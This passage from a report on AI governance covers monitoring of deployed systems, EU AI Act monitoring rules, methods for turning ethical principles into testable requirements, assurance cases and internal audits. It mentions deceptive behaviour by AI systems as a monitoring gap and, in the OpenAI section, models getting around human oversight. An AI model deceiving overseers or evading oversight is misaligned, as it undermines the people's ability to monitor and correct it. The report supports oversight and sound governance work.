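Drafters may also leave the later phases open because nobody can yet tell them what to require. The most detailed evidence for this comes from *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), also known as NIST AI 800-4. It reports on three workshops held in April and May 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. One was for staff of US federal agencies, one for a small group of outside specialists, and the largest for members of the NIST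 AI Consortium. In total, about 200 outside experts from universities and industry took part. The team also reviewed 87 papers, starting from 23 and adding others through citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop comments by theme.

They grouped monitoring into six categories, each with its own problems.

| Category | Question | Main gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|
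| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Setting baselines and thresholds; detecting drift; comparing models; finding reliable correct answers; tracking performance over long periods |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered across many machines; indirect costs, such as human labour |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output of high quality? | Little research on how people and AI affect each other over time; poor knowledge of users and their intentions; the burden of collecting feedback |
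| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour by the system |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant rules? | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service; a complex and changing set of policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit; incident logs that miss widely spread harms; little sight of how people use openly released models |

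The functionality row provides separate evidence for Chakraborty's main complaint. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and they wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction. Correct answers are also much harder to get after release. The letter-sorting team knows which caseworker should receive each letter during testing, but in live use it may learn of an error only when a caseworker sends a letter back, and it will never discover some errors.

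Other problems affect all six categories. Participants complained of a lack of standards and guidelines, and were often unsure what to measure, which tools to trust or what to do when a monitor found something odd. Good measures also depend heavily on how a system is used. An error rate tolerable in a film recommender could be disastrous in a hospital, and participants said that differing measures made it hard to build shared monitoring tools. Generative AI adds another difficulty because the same instruction can produce different results.

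Monitoring can also conflict with privacy. Detailed logs make faults easier to trace but may expose what users typed, and the law may prevent a company from sharing logs that contain personal data. Even without legal obstacles, organisations share information poorly. Model developers often don't know how customers use their products, and customers can't see inside the models. Participants also didn't know where to report bad model behaviour that wasn't an ordinary security flaw.

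Money and incentives make this worse. Monitoring takes computing power, staff time and expertise that many organisations lack, and one participant said customers had to want monitoring before anyone would pay for it. Companies compete to release products quickly and have little reason to publicise incidents that could damage them. Internal procedures can also slow the work. One participant described waiting months for approval of studies that were exempt from the usual rules on research with people.

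Rao and colleagues also list questions the field has not settled, including who should monitor, how often, and who should fix the problems that monitoring reveals. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

These are experts' opinions about what is difficult, not measurements of how often monitoring fails. The CAISI team worked from notes instead of recordings, and its report mainly covers advanced generative AI. Still, the complaints are consistent with earlier work. Lu and colleagues found in 2021 that risk assessment was often a "done-once-and-forget" step in development. Their interviewees wanted continuous monitoring after deployment but found little guidance on it in existing engineering practices.

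Researchers may have added to the neglect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) surveys unsolved problems in managing the risks of the most advanced general-purpose systems, but leaves out monitoring and review "to keep the scope manageable". That is a reasonable choice for one paper, but if many researchers make it, the later phases will stay poorly understood.

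Immature methods are a good explanation of why frameworks don't set numerical limits for chatbots and AI agents, but a poor explanation of the missing baseline. Most of the problems that Rao and colleagues describe concern continuing operation, which the frameworks cover better than activation. Some baselines are also easy to record, such as how many letters of each kind arrive in a month, and software teams were monitoring live systems long before modern AI. The lack of requirements may also partly explain why the methods are immature, since a company has less reason to develop good monitoring methods while no standard requires them.

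### How the EU's monitoring template became voluntary

Lawmakers sometimes decide against adding detail when they have the chance. As first adopted, *Chapter IX* of the European Union's AI Act required the European Commission to issue, by 2 February 2026, a binding template for post-market monitoring plans, with a list of the elements each plan must include (Article 72(3)). The template would have filled a gap. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) notes that little was known about the plan beyond its scope and some general recommendations.

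In November 2025, before the deadline, the Commission proposed the Omnibus. The European Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May 2026, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July. Under the new Article 72(3), the provider must still have a monitoring plan, but the Commission now only has to issue guidance, "including a template", by 2 September 2027.

The European Union gives its reasons in recital 41 of the amending regulation, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose. There, the EU says it should impose harmonised conditions "only where strictly necessary", and that dropping the binding template gives providers "more flexibility" to design monitoring that suits their organisation. The EU also recognises that providers need clarity about how to comply, so the Commission must still publish a template, now described as voluntary.

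The lawmakers chose this deliberately as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden of the Act, but they didn't single out the later phases. The same recital removes the Commission's power to adopt binding acts on two other subjects, the codes of practice for general-purpose models and for labelling AI-generated content.

Some of the remaining vagueness exists because guidance and standards are late. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, reports that the Commission missed its August 2025 deadline for guidance on serious incidents and began consulting on a draft that September. The final version was still unpublished when the Forum wrote its summary in the summer of 2026. European technical standards for high-risk systems are also late.

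### When the high-risk duties begin

The Omnibus also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Secondary sources disagree about whether it did the same for Article 72 (post-market monitoring) and Article 73 (reporting serious incidents). The dates below come from the amended Articles 111 and 113.

| Provisions | Date |
|---|---|
| The Act in general, including Articles 72 and 73 | 2 August 2026 |
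| Main duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Main duties for high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The amended Article 113 postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and most duties of providers and deployers. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so formally they have applied since 2 August 2026. In practice they should have no effect yet, because they cover only high-risk systems and the classification rules are still postponed. The amended text does not state this outright, but on this reading the first monitoring and reporting duties begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028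 for Annex I products.

The original wording of the *EU AI Act* may have added to the confusion. Article 113 delayed "Article 6(1) and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", a phrase broad enough to include monitoring duties outside Chapter III. The new version lists specific sections instead.

A provider of hiring software could therefore receive the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans only three months before it needs a plan. Providers that want to prepare earlier will have to decide for themselves what a good plan contains.

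### When flexible wording works

One good reason to leave detail out is that detailed rules can go out of date quickly, particularly in a field where a supplier may replace its model several times a year. Rao and colleagues quote a warning that standards written today are "unlikely to be sufficient in a year". Ziosi and colleagues make the related point that most existing AI risk standards were developed for narrow systems, before general-purpose AI became prominent. A rule that specified the right accuracy test for a 2021 image classifier would not help someone monitor an AI agent that books travel very much.

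Detailed rules can also be a poor fit for some uses. A weekly accuracy check might be excessive for software that suggests meeting times and far too infrequent for software that adjusts drug doses. Mittelstadt accepts that ambiguity, at best, lets people work out what a principle requires in their own context. The Omnibus gives a similar reason for letting providers design their own monitoring.

Precise rules can also encourage box-ticking. Mittelstadt cites research showing that people often follow codes of ethics in letter but not in spirit, or treat them as checklists. Participants in the CAISI workshops raised Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people are under pressure to meet it. If the department had to keep its overall routing accuracy above 95 per cent, its staff might concentrate on common letters and neglect rare ones about children at risk, because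 errors on so few letters would barely change the overall figure.

These arguments justify leaving a number or method open, but not leaving open who has to choose it. Article 72 is flexible but still requires the provider to write a monitoring plan, which authorities can examine. The OECD's principle on risk management is weaker because it assigns no particular decision to anyone. The main frameworks mostly don't assign responsibility for setting the baseline at go-live or warning other organisations. One of Rao and colleagues' participants raised the same problem of unassigned responsibility by asking, "Who should do monitoring?"

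Someone also has to check the choices organisations make. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which simply having a code of conduct had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. Enforcement of the AI Act is still at an early stage. Member states had until August 2025 to designate their supervisory authorities, but by the summer of 2026 only a few had notified the Commission of their official contact points, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

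A rule can assign a decision without making it in advance. For example, it could require the department to name an official who sets an accuracy limit for each type of letter before launch, records the reasons and reviews the limit after three months. The department would still choose the limits, and an auditor could check whether it had done so.

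## How is a broad principle turned into a requirement that can be tested?

A testable requirement specifies a measure, a threshold, a time or trigger for checking, and someone who must act if the system fails. "The software should treat letter-writers fairly" specifies none of these. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers have developed methods for turning such principles into requirements. Their methods produce different things, but all of them move from the general to the specific in steps, and at each step somebody has to make a choice that the principle doesn't settle.

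### From value to norm to design requirement

In *Design for values* (2024), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel describes the values hierarchy, which has three levels. Values, at the top, are general descriptions of what is morally desirable. Norms state what it means to respect a value in a particular setting. Design requirements, at the bottom, are specific enough for an engineer to build to. A post by the research institute Delft Design for Values (2018) mentions his example of housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, one norm is that hens should have enough living space, and a design requirement could be a minimum floor area per bird.

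Anyone specifying a value first has to decide what it means. Van de Poel shows why this matters using the example of privacy in a health app, and finds at least three meanings of privacy in the literature.

- **Secrecy:** other people should not know the information. The app should collect as little data as possible, store it anonymously where it can, and delete it after a time.
- **Control:** people should decide who sees what. The app needs a database of users' choices and a screen where they can change them.
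- **Contextual integrity:** data should go only where people find it fitting, such as to a doctor but not to an employer. The design team has to establish those expectations first and then build them into the app.

An app could satisfy one meaning of a principle and fail another. If it deleted every record after a month, it would protect secrecy, but patients would lose control of their data because they could not show a new doctor two years of readings.

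*Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) stresses that a lower item is there "for the sake of" the one above it but is not deduced from it. Designers cannot calculate a floor area from the idea of animal welfare, but they can ask whether a norm is an appropriate response to the value, and whether all the norms together are enough. A department that buys finished software can also start from a requirement and ask what purpose it serves. If the supplier's product sends a letter to a human whenever its confidence falls below 80 per cent, the department can ask what that limit is for and whether 80 per cent serves that purpose.

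Values also conflict. Van de Poel lists four responses: weigh the values on a common scale, set a minimum for each, specify one of them differently, or look for a new design that avoids the conflict. Most thresholds in AI governance are minimums. People who disagree about values may still be able to agree on a requirement for different reasons. For example, a caseworkers' union and a budget officer might both support a one-day limit for urgent letters. But Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise can reflect the views of whoever has the most power.

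The method produces a written chain of reasons that ends in requirements. Van de Poel includes monitoring in the wider design process because some effects of a technology appear only in use, but the three levels do not specify when a check should happen or who should do it. *Governance by Glass-Box* (2019) partly fills this gap by adding an observation stage. Its lowest-level requirements concern only a system's inputs and outputs, so people can check them on a running system without seeing inside it. For software that advises on mortgages, one norm becomes a restriction on the type of data that may enter the system. *Let it RAIN for Social Good* (2022) develops this into a reusable hierarchy, whose norms can form the basis of a questionnaire, an automatic test or continual monitoring.

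### Grades instead of pass or fail

The VCIO model (values, criteria, indicators and observables) adds a level and replaces the single requirement with a scale. It comes from the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020), which applies it to transparency, justice and accountability. Criteria define when a value is met. Nobody can observe a criterion directly, so the indicators are questions about it and the observables are the possible answers. For the letter-sorting software, the levels might look like this.

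| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | Transparency |
| Criterion | Letter-writers can find out that software sorted their letter |
| Indicator | Where does the department tell them? |
| Observables | In every acknowledgement (best grade); only on its website (middle grade); nowhere (worst grade) |

The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that helped publish the model, describes a proposed label that would show a product's rating on each of six values. These values were chosen after an analysis of more than 100 sets of ethics guidelines. A buyer could then see that a product was strong on privacy but weak on reliability, which a single seal of approval would not show.

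The German engineering association VDE later turned the model into a specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*. It covers transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability, but has no separate section for environmental sustainability, the sixth value on the proposed label. It also has rules for combining indicators into "trust classes". Combining grades is risky because a high grade for paperwork could offset a low grade for biased results. That may be why the specification has "negative anchor" indicators as well as ordinary scored ones.

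VCIO produces a profile of a system on the day someone assesses it. The indicators can cover operation after release, such as how often staff compare error rates between groups. But the four levels do not require anyone to repeat the assessment or act on a grade.

### Asking the people affected

IEEE 7000-2021, a standard from an international engineering association, sets out a process for deriving requirements from the values of the people a system affects. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, summarises it in three steps:

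1. Identify the stakeholders and what they care about.
2. Translate those values into technical requirements.
3. Check repeatedly that the system's behaviour matches the declared principles.

In the letter-sorting case, the project team would talk to caseworkers, letter-writers and perhaps an advice charity. The charity might explain that people writing in a second language rarely use the word "urgent", even when they are about to lose their home. The team could then require the software to recognise urgency from facts such as an eviction date. An engineer working only from the word "fairness" probably wouldn't have thought of this requirement.

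*Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020), which describes a related approach, explains why a team should start from values instead of existing norms or users' needs. Politicians can abuse norms, for example by making total transparency a norm so they can watch citizens. Users' needs do not cover every value, because many users do not experience a loss of privacy as an unmet need.

Designers who start from stakeholders have to examine what they hear, because people can care about things that are not morally valuable. Van de Poel gives the example of people who think it important to treat others differently because of their race or age. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, add that stakeholders may fail to mention an important value and that designers may have overlooked a crucial group. They recommend combining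 consultation with a list of known AI concerns, so that each fills gaps in the other.

The standard is better than the values hierarchy at involving people with authority. *Implementing AI Ethics* (Agbese, Khan and Mohanani, 2023) says that under the standard, top managers should set expectations for ethical requirements and verify the results, rather than leave this to developers. The standard is weaker on what happens after release. Its title refers to ethical concerns "during system design", and Catapang judges that the IEEE 7000 series covers data work and training clearly, but deployment and monitoring only in part.

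### Software requirements, patterns and question sets

Software engineers have a method for turning vague requests into specifications, and some researchers have tried to apply it to ethical principles. The method separates functional requirements, which describe what the software must do, from non-functional ones, which describe qualities such as speed or security.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, sorted Australia's eight AI ethics principles into two groups. Five, including fairness, privacy and reliability, resemble non-functional qualities. The other three (transparency, contestability and accountability) concern governance and usually require a particular function in the software or the organisation. Contestability, for instance, requires a way for people to challenge a decision.

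This sorting helps a team see what kind of test it needs. A tester can check in an afternoon whether the letter-sorting service has an appeal form, but not whether appeals help. Testing for fairness requires a measure and a limit. Zhu and colleagues accept that teams can check some qualities only by asking whether developers followed good practice. They also argue that nobody can fully specify an AI system's goals in advance, because such systems solve problems with some independence, so they consider validation after deployment a necessary part of the method.

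Pattern catalogues move closer to practice by collecting patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring problems. Lu and colleagues, who work at the same Australian research agency, created a template that records who should use each pattern, at which stage, for which principles, and with what benefits and drawbacks. One pattern for the operation stage is a "continuous validator", which watches a running system and raises alerts. Its stated drawback is that it works poorly for risks that are hard to quantify. An "audit black box", similar to a flight recorder, helps investigators assign responsibility but slows the system down and takes extra work to build. These patterns cover the period after release and specify what to build, but the team still has to choose the limits.

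Catapang proposes actual limits. At every stage of the lifecycle, a system would have to pass a "gate" with numerical thresholds, a second for legal and procedural duties, and a third for carbon and water use. Failing a gate can stop a release or send a running system back to an earlier version. One suggested trigger is a difference of more than 0.1 in outcomes between groups. In Catapang's example, a customer-service chatbot recommends refunds in 65 per cent of cases for one group and 55 per cent for another:

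|0.65 − 0.55| = 0.10

The chatbot is exactly on the limit, but this doesn't show whether it is unfair, because one group might have had more valid claims. Catapang says that suitable thresholds depend on the setting, and has published a plan for testing the gates but no results, so 0.1 is at best a starting point.

Question sets are easier to use. The best known is probably the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, which an expert group of the European Commission published in 2020. Others, such as a checklist by Han and Choi, cover principles throughout the AI lifecycle. In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) criticise such lists because most questions need only a yes or no and come with no further guidance. They also note that the Commission group's list has no quantitative evaluation of fairness or explainability.

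A department that looks at one chart a year could truthfully answer yes to "Do you monitor for bias?" A better question would be "What was the gap between language groups at the last check, and who saw the result?" Even good questions produce only a record of answers, and they cover the period after release only if somebody asks them again. Zhou and Chen would replace lists of questions with assurance cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence.

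### Interpreting a broad legal duty

Lawyers face a similar problem when a rule uses words such as "appropriate" or "clear". For example, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, applies to companies that sign the code and provide the most advanced models. Commitment 8 requires them to define "clear responsibilities" for managing systemic risks, allocate enough resources to the people responsible, and promote a healthy risk culture.

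Measure 8.1 divides the first of these duties into four responsibilities. A company counts as fulfilling the measure if it assigns them as follows, as appropriate for its risks. Small and medium-sized companies have simpler options.

| Responsibility | Task | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversee how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or a suitable independent body |
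| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development, with managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Support and check the risk work, and carry out risk assessments | At least one executive who is not responsible for research or product development |
| Assurance | Report to the supervisory board or an independent body on whether the risk work is adequate | A party such as the head of internal audit, supported by auditors |

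The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, takes the interpretation further, using three common legal methods. Literal interpretation is based on the ordinary meaning of the words, systematic interpretation on the surrounding text and related law, and teleological interpretation on the purpose of the rule. The report compares the results with practice in other safety-critical industries, then turns them into priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

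The code shows how the three methods can work together. Suppose a company's chief risk officer has no formal role in research but receives a bonus for every model launched on time. On a literal reading, this officer isn't responsible for product development and could hold the monitoring role. The surrounding text weakens that reading, because Measure 8.3 gives incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking as one sign of a healthy culture. The code also calls for every measure to be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A checklist writer could reasonably ask how the officer is paid, as well as whether the officer manages a product team.

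Legal interpretation is good for identifying an owner, which most of the other methods don't do. It also covers the period after release, because the code applies throughout a model's life and the owner's responsibilities include responding to serious incidents. However, a checklist of appointments can only establish that somebody has the job, so a company could satisfy it with a risk committee that approves whatever it receives.

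The code also has limited legal force. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), it binds only the companies that sign it. They may rely on it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but unlike following an official harmonised standard, following the code does not create a legal presumption that they comply. The presumption in the code's Measure 8.1 applies only to that measure.

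### A worked example: urgent letters in two languages

Suppose the department with the letter-sorting software serves people who write in two languages and has adopted the principle of fairness. It first has to choose which meaning of fairness to use, and it settles on the norm that nobody with an urgent problem should wait longer because of the language they write in.

The norm concerns urgent letters because delaying them does the most damage. It concerns language because the software was probably trained on far more letters in one language than in the other. The department can also tell the language from the letter itself, so it doesn't have to ask people about their ethnicity. Catapang similarly uses language codes as groups because they do not identify individuals.

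The next step down is a requirement that the share of urgent letters routed within one day differ by at most 5 percentage points between the two languages. The 5-point limit does not follow from the idea of fairness, and a critic could defend 3 or 8. To make the requirement testable, the department also has to specify the practical details.

| Part | The department's choice |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of urgent letters that reach the right caseworker within one day, for each language |
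| Threshold | A gap of at most 5 percentage points |
| Data | Language, time of arrival, time the right caseworker received the letter, and a caseworker's judgement of whether it was urgent |
| Schedule | Every four months |
| Owner | The head of the correspondence service |
| Action on failure | Staff sort letters in the slower language by hand from the next working day; the owner finds the cause and repeats the check before automatic sorting resumes |

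The judgement of urgency is the easiest part to get wrong. If the department counted only letters that the software had labelled urgent, it would miss every urgent letter that the software had labelled routine. Caseworkers therefore need to judge a random sample of all letters without seeing the software's labels.

The schedule depends on arithmetic. Suppose the true rates are 90 per cent in one language and 85 per cent in the other. In a small sample, chance could easily hide that gap or exaggerate it. Statisticians commonly accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when none exists, and ask for 80 per cent power, which means detecting a real difference of the stated size four times out of five. For two groups of equal size, the number of letters needed in each is roughly

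n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.05 is the gap the department wants to detect. Because the gap is squared, halving it would roughly quadruple the number of letters.

If the office receives 40 urgent letters a week in each language, it needs 17 weeks, or about four months, to collect 680 in each. A weekly check would mostly measure luck. Even if the software got 90 per cent right in both languages, the observed gap would exceed 5 points in about one week out of three, and staff would soon learn to ignore the result. If one language were ten times as common as the other, about 430 letters in the less common one would be enough, instead of 680.

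The calculation also doesn't quite match the requirement, because it gives the sample needed to detect a difference between the two rates, not to show that the gap is within 5 points. If the true gap were 2 points (90 against 88 per cent), the office would need about 1,340 letters in each language for an 80 per cent chance of showing, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, that the gap is below 5 points. The department therefore has to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. It could keep the software running until someone demonstrates a problem, which leaves letter-writers with the risk, or pay for sorting by hand until someone demonstrates that there isn't one.

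A small office could get around this by combining its figures with those of other offices that use the same software on similar letters. It could also run a rougher weekly check for serious failures, since about 30 letters in each language are enough to tell 90 per cent from 60. The EU code applies similar reasoning to much larger systems. The European Commission's glossary for the code lists large enough samples and statistical power among the signs of a sound model evaluation.

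### When a measure misses the principle

The department could meet this requirement and still treat people unfairly. If the software routed only 40 per cent of urgent letters on time in both languages, the gap would be zero. A minimum rate for each language would fix that, but other problems would remain. For example, the measure counts people from the minority community who write in the majority language as part of the majority group, so it would not show a delay that affects only them.

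Umbrello and van de Poel use an imaginary tax office to show how a reasonable requirement can fail to protect the value behind it. The office wants software that selects tax returns for extra scrutiny, and the value is freedom from bias. The obvious requirement is to keep ethnicity out of the data. But postcodes can stand in for ethnicity, so the office removes those too. The software could still pick up bias from unrepresentative training data or from the past judgements of civil servants. It could even behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote and nobody can find by inspecting the software. Because the office could meet every requirement about its data and still have biased software, Umbrello and van de Poel want monitoring and redesign to continue throughout the system's life.

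The letter requirement avoids that trap because it measures results instead of restricting data, but it still faces the problem that people define fairness in conflicting ways. Suppose there are 1,000 letters in each language, but urgent letters are twice as common in language A.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| All letters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Urgent letters | 200 | 100 |
| Urgent letters sent to the fast track | 180 (90%) | 90 (90%) |
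| Routine letters sent there by mistake | 40 (5%) | 45 (5%) |
| Share of all letters sent to the fast track | 22% | 13.5% |
| Share of fast-track letters that are really urgent | 82% | 67% |

By the department's definition the software is fair, because an urgent letter has the same chance of reaching the fast track in either language. Someone who thinks fairness means fast-tracking the same share of letters in each language would see a gap of 8.5 percentage points. Perfect sorting would widen that gap to 10 points, at 20 per cent against 10. A caseworker might object that a third of the fast-track letters in language B turn out to be routine, so staff may start to take that pile less seriously. The department can't satisfy all three views by improving the software, because the groups differ in how often they have urgent problems. It has to choose a definition and give its reasons.

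The best reply to the objection is that people can contest a stated measure and get it changed. An advice charity can argue that the 5-point limit should be 3, or that the department has chosen the wrong groups. If the department says only that it values fairness, the charity has much less to contest. The software will also treat the two languages in some particular way even if nobody has decided which way is acceptable, so leaving the measure out does not avoid the choice. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* makes a similar case for the values hierarchy, which shows how stakeholders interpret a value and which requirements follow from it.

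Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, applies this argument to the companies that build the most advanced models. When they report that a model is safe, they have already decided what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Martino Lena argues that nobody makes them disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This slightly understates the existing rules, because Measure 10.1 of the EU code requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk work. However, they have to show this record to the AI Office only on request, and outsiders can't see it.

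So the reply works only if the department publishes the measure and someone has the power to change it. Officials can also give a number more authority than it deserves, treating any gap below 5 points as proof of fairness. A fixed date for reviewing the definition, separate from the regular check of the figures, would help with that.

Reviews are also necessary because values change. Van de Poel describes several ways this can happen, including when new values appear or old ones take on new meanings. When Google released its Glass headset, for example, people felt that it invaded their privacy even when it wasn't recording. A requirement that covered only recorded data would not have addressed their complaint.

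### What practitioners do

Interviews suggest that many teams don't turn principles into testable requirements. Lu and colleagues found that scientists and engineers either left ethical requirements out or stated them as broad aims that nobody could verify. One interviewee described a project to forecast the yield of a grass species. Its stated purpose included an environmental benefit, and people felt good about working on it, but neither gave them a requirement they could test.

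Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the 21 interviews, fairness in 10 and human-centred values in 3, even though every interviewee had received a summary of all eight Australian principles beforehand. When two principles conflicted, developers usually followed one and overrode the other, without asking stakeholders to decide. At least one interviewee wanted measurements that would warn a team when it was still compliant but approaching its threshold, which is close to a testable requirement. All of the interviewees worked at one research institute, so commercial teams may behave differently.

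Agbese and colleagues interviewed middle and senior managers at ten Finnish software companies. The only ethical requirements they consistently recognised were privacy and data governance, which they treated as legal requirements. When asked about AI ethics, one manager said, "I always try to operate within the moral principle that we have". Agbese and colleagues think managers could handle technical robustness as a form of risk, and social and environmental well-being as part of sustainability, since companies already manage risk and sustainability.

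The Finnish sample is small, the researchers found most of the participants through personal contacts, and one participant belonged to their own research group. Both sets of interviews also took place before the main duties of the EU AI Act were in force. Still, in both, privacy was the principle backed by an established law, and the one managers had turned into a company requirement. The letter-sorting department may find it harder to get a fairness limit onto a manager's list unless the law or a senior official requires it.

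## How can anyone show that a requirement is met, and do such checks work?

After writing a testable requirement, a department still has to convince others that its software meets it. Organisations mostly use four methods, which check different things.

| Method | What people examine | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance case | The reasoning that links evidence to a specific claim | The claim is well supported, provided the assumptions hold | Whether the assumptions still hold after release |
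| Internal audit | One product's design, documents and test results | The organisation looked for risks and recorded them | Whether its own staff would stop a profitable product |
| Certification of a management system | The organisation's procedures | Suitable procedures exist and staff follow them | Whether any particular system works well |
| Technical test suite | A model's outputs on a fixed set of tests | How the model did on those tests | Real use, and any duty that no test covers |

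The best field evidence on whether such checks work comes from New York City, where employers have had to publish yearly bias audits of some hiring software since 2023.

### An assurance case for the letter-sorting software

An assurance case uses evidence to support a stated claim about a system in a stated setting. Zhou and Chen prefer this to a list of questions. If the claim is about safety, people usually call the assurance case a safety case. Regulators in nuclear power and offshore oil have required safety cases for decades.

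Suppose the department wants to show that its letter-sorting software meets the fairness requirement worked out earlier. A short assurance case might contain the following.

- **Claim:** in this department, the share of urgent letters that reach the right caseworker within one day differs by at most 5 percentage points between the two languages.
- **Argument:** the software will handle new letters much as it handled a large, representative sample of old ones.
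- **Evidence:** staff replayed 1,400 old urgent letters in each language through the mail system. In language A, 90 per cent reached the right caseworker in time, and in language B, 88 per cent.

The gap in the trial was 2 points, but chance could have made it look smaller than it is. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval is

0.02 ± 1.96 × √((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) ÷ 1,400) ≈ 0.02 ± 0.023

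The interval runs from about −0.3 to 4.3 points. Its upper end is below 5, so the trial supports the claim for letters like those in the sample. The case also depends on assumptions that could fail after release.

| Assumption | What would defeat it | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| New letters resemble the old ones | A new benefit brings in letters unlike any in the trial | Staff who compare the mix of letters each month |
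| Caseworkers judge urgency alike in both languages | A new team applies a stricter standard to language B | A second caseworker who rereads a sample |
| The software stays the same | The supplier replaces the model | The contract manager, if the contract requires notice |
| Enough caseworkers read each language | Two of the three who read language B leave | The team leader |

The last of these is unrelated to the software, so a staffing problem could make the department break its own fairness requirement while every test of the model still gave the same result. The trial data would still be accurate but would no longer support the claim, so someone has to reopen the case when an assumption fails.

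Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, makes a similar point by separating monitoring, which tracks how a system behaves, from assurance, which means deciding whether it is still acceptable to run it. A dashboard could show a 9-point gap for months without anyone having to act on it. Alsayed proposes readiness grades and escalation states that would link such a reading to a decision, for example to restrict the system or assess it again. Alsayed works for an AI assurance business, and the evaluation covers mainly facial recognition, so the proposal needs testing elsewhere.

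An assurance case can't guarantee honest reasoning, because the people who write it often want its claim to be true. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had recently completed a safety case for the type, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. The letter-sorting department could reduce this risk by asking an advice charity to try to disprove the claim, perhaps with urgent letters that never use the word "urgent".

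### OpenAI's safety cases and staged reviews

OpenAI has begun to apply the idea to its most advanced models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI wrote that this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, which it called an "aspirational north star". It accepted that AI safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

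In November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and from there to public release. The main safeguards differ by stage:

- **Research:** OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments.
- **Use by staff:** it tests whether models behave as intended and monitors them closely.
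- **Public release:** it adds protection against misuse and misbehaviour at scale.

Most of the lifecycles described earlier have one deployment stage, but OpenAI's has two. The extra stage makes sense because OpenAI's staff may use a model for real work long before any customer does, and a rule that applied only when a product went on sale would miss that period. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers some internal use, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight.

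These are a company's statements about its own practice, and they don't show how often a review has held a model back. OpenAI has also started a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the pilot's protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The pilot would be most informative if an assessor could publish a finding that a model should not have moved to the next stage.

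### Internal audits with the SMACTR method

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of them then at Google, set out a method for auditing a company's own AI products. The method, SMACTR, is named for its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The supplier's auditors might apply them to the letter-sorting software as follows.

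1. **Scoping.** They establish what the product is for, which principles apply and whom it could harm, such as someone whose eviction notice goes to the wrong desk.
2. **Mapping.** They find out who built each part and who has a stake in it, interview staff, and begin a list of ways the product could fail.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the documents that the developers should have kept, including descriptions of the training data and the model. A missing document is itself a finding.
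4. **Testing.** They try the product on difficult letters and rank the possible failures by how likely and how serious they are.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles from the first stage and agree on a plan to reduce the risks. Managers can then decide whether to launch.

Internal auditors can see training data, code and abandoned versions, and can raise a problem before the product harms anyone, which outside auditors often can't do. In New York, employers and the auditors they hire typically have no direct access to the inner workings of the hiring software, which usually belongs to a vendor.

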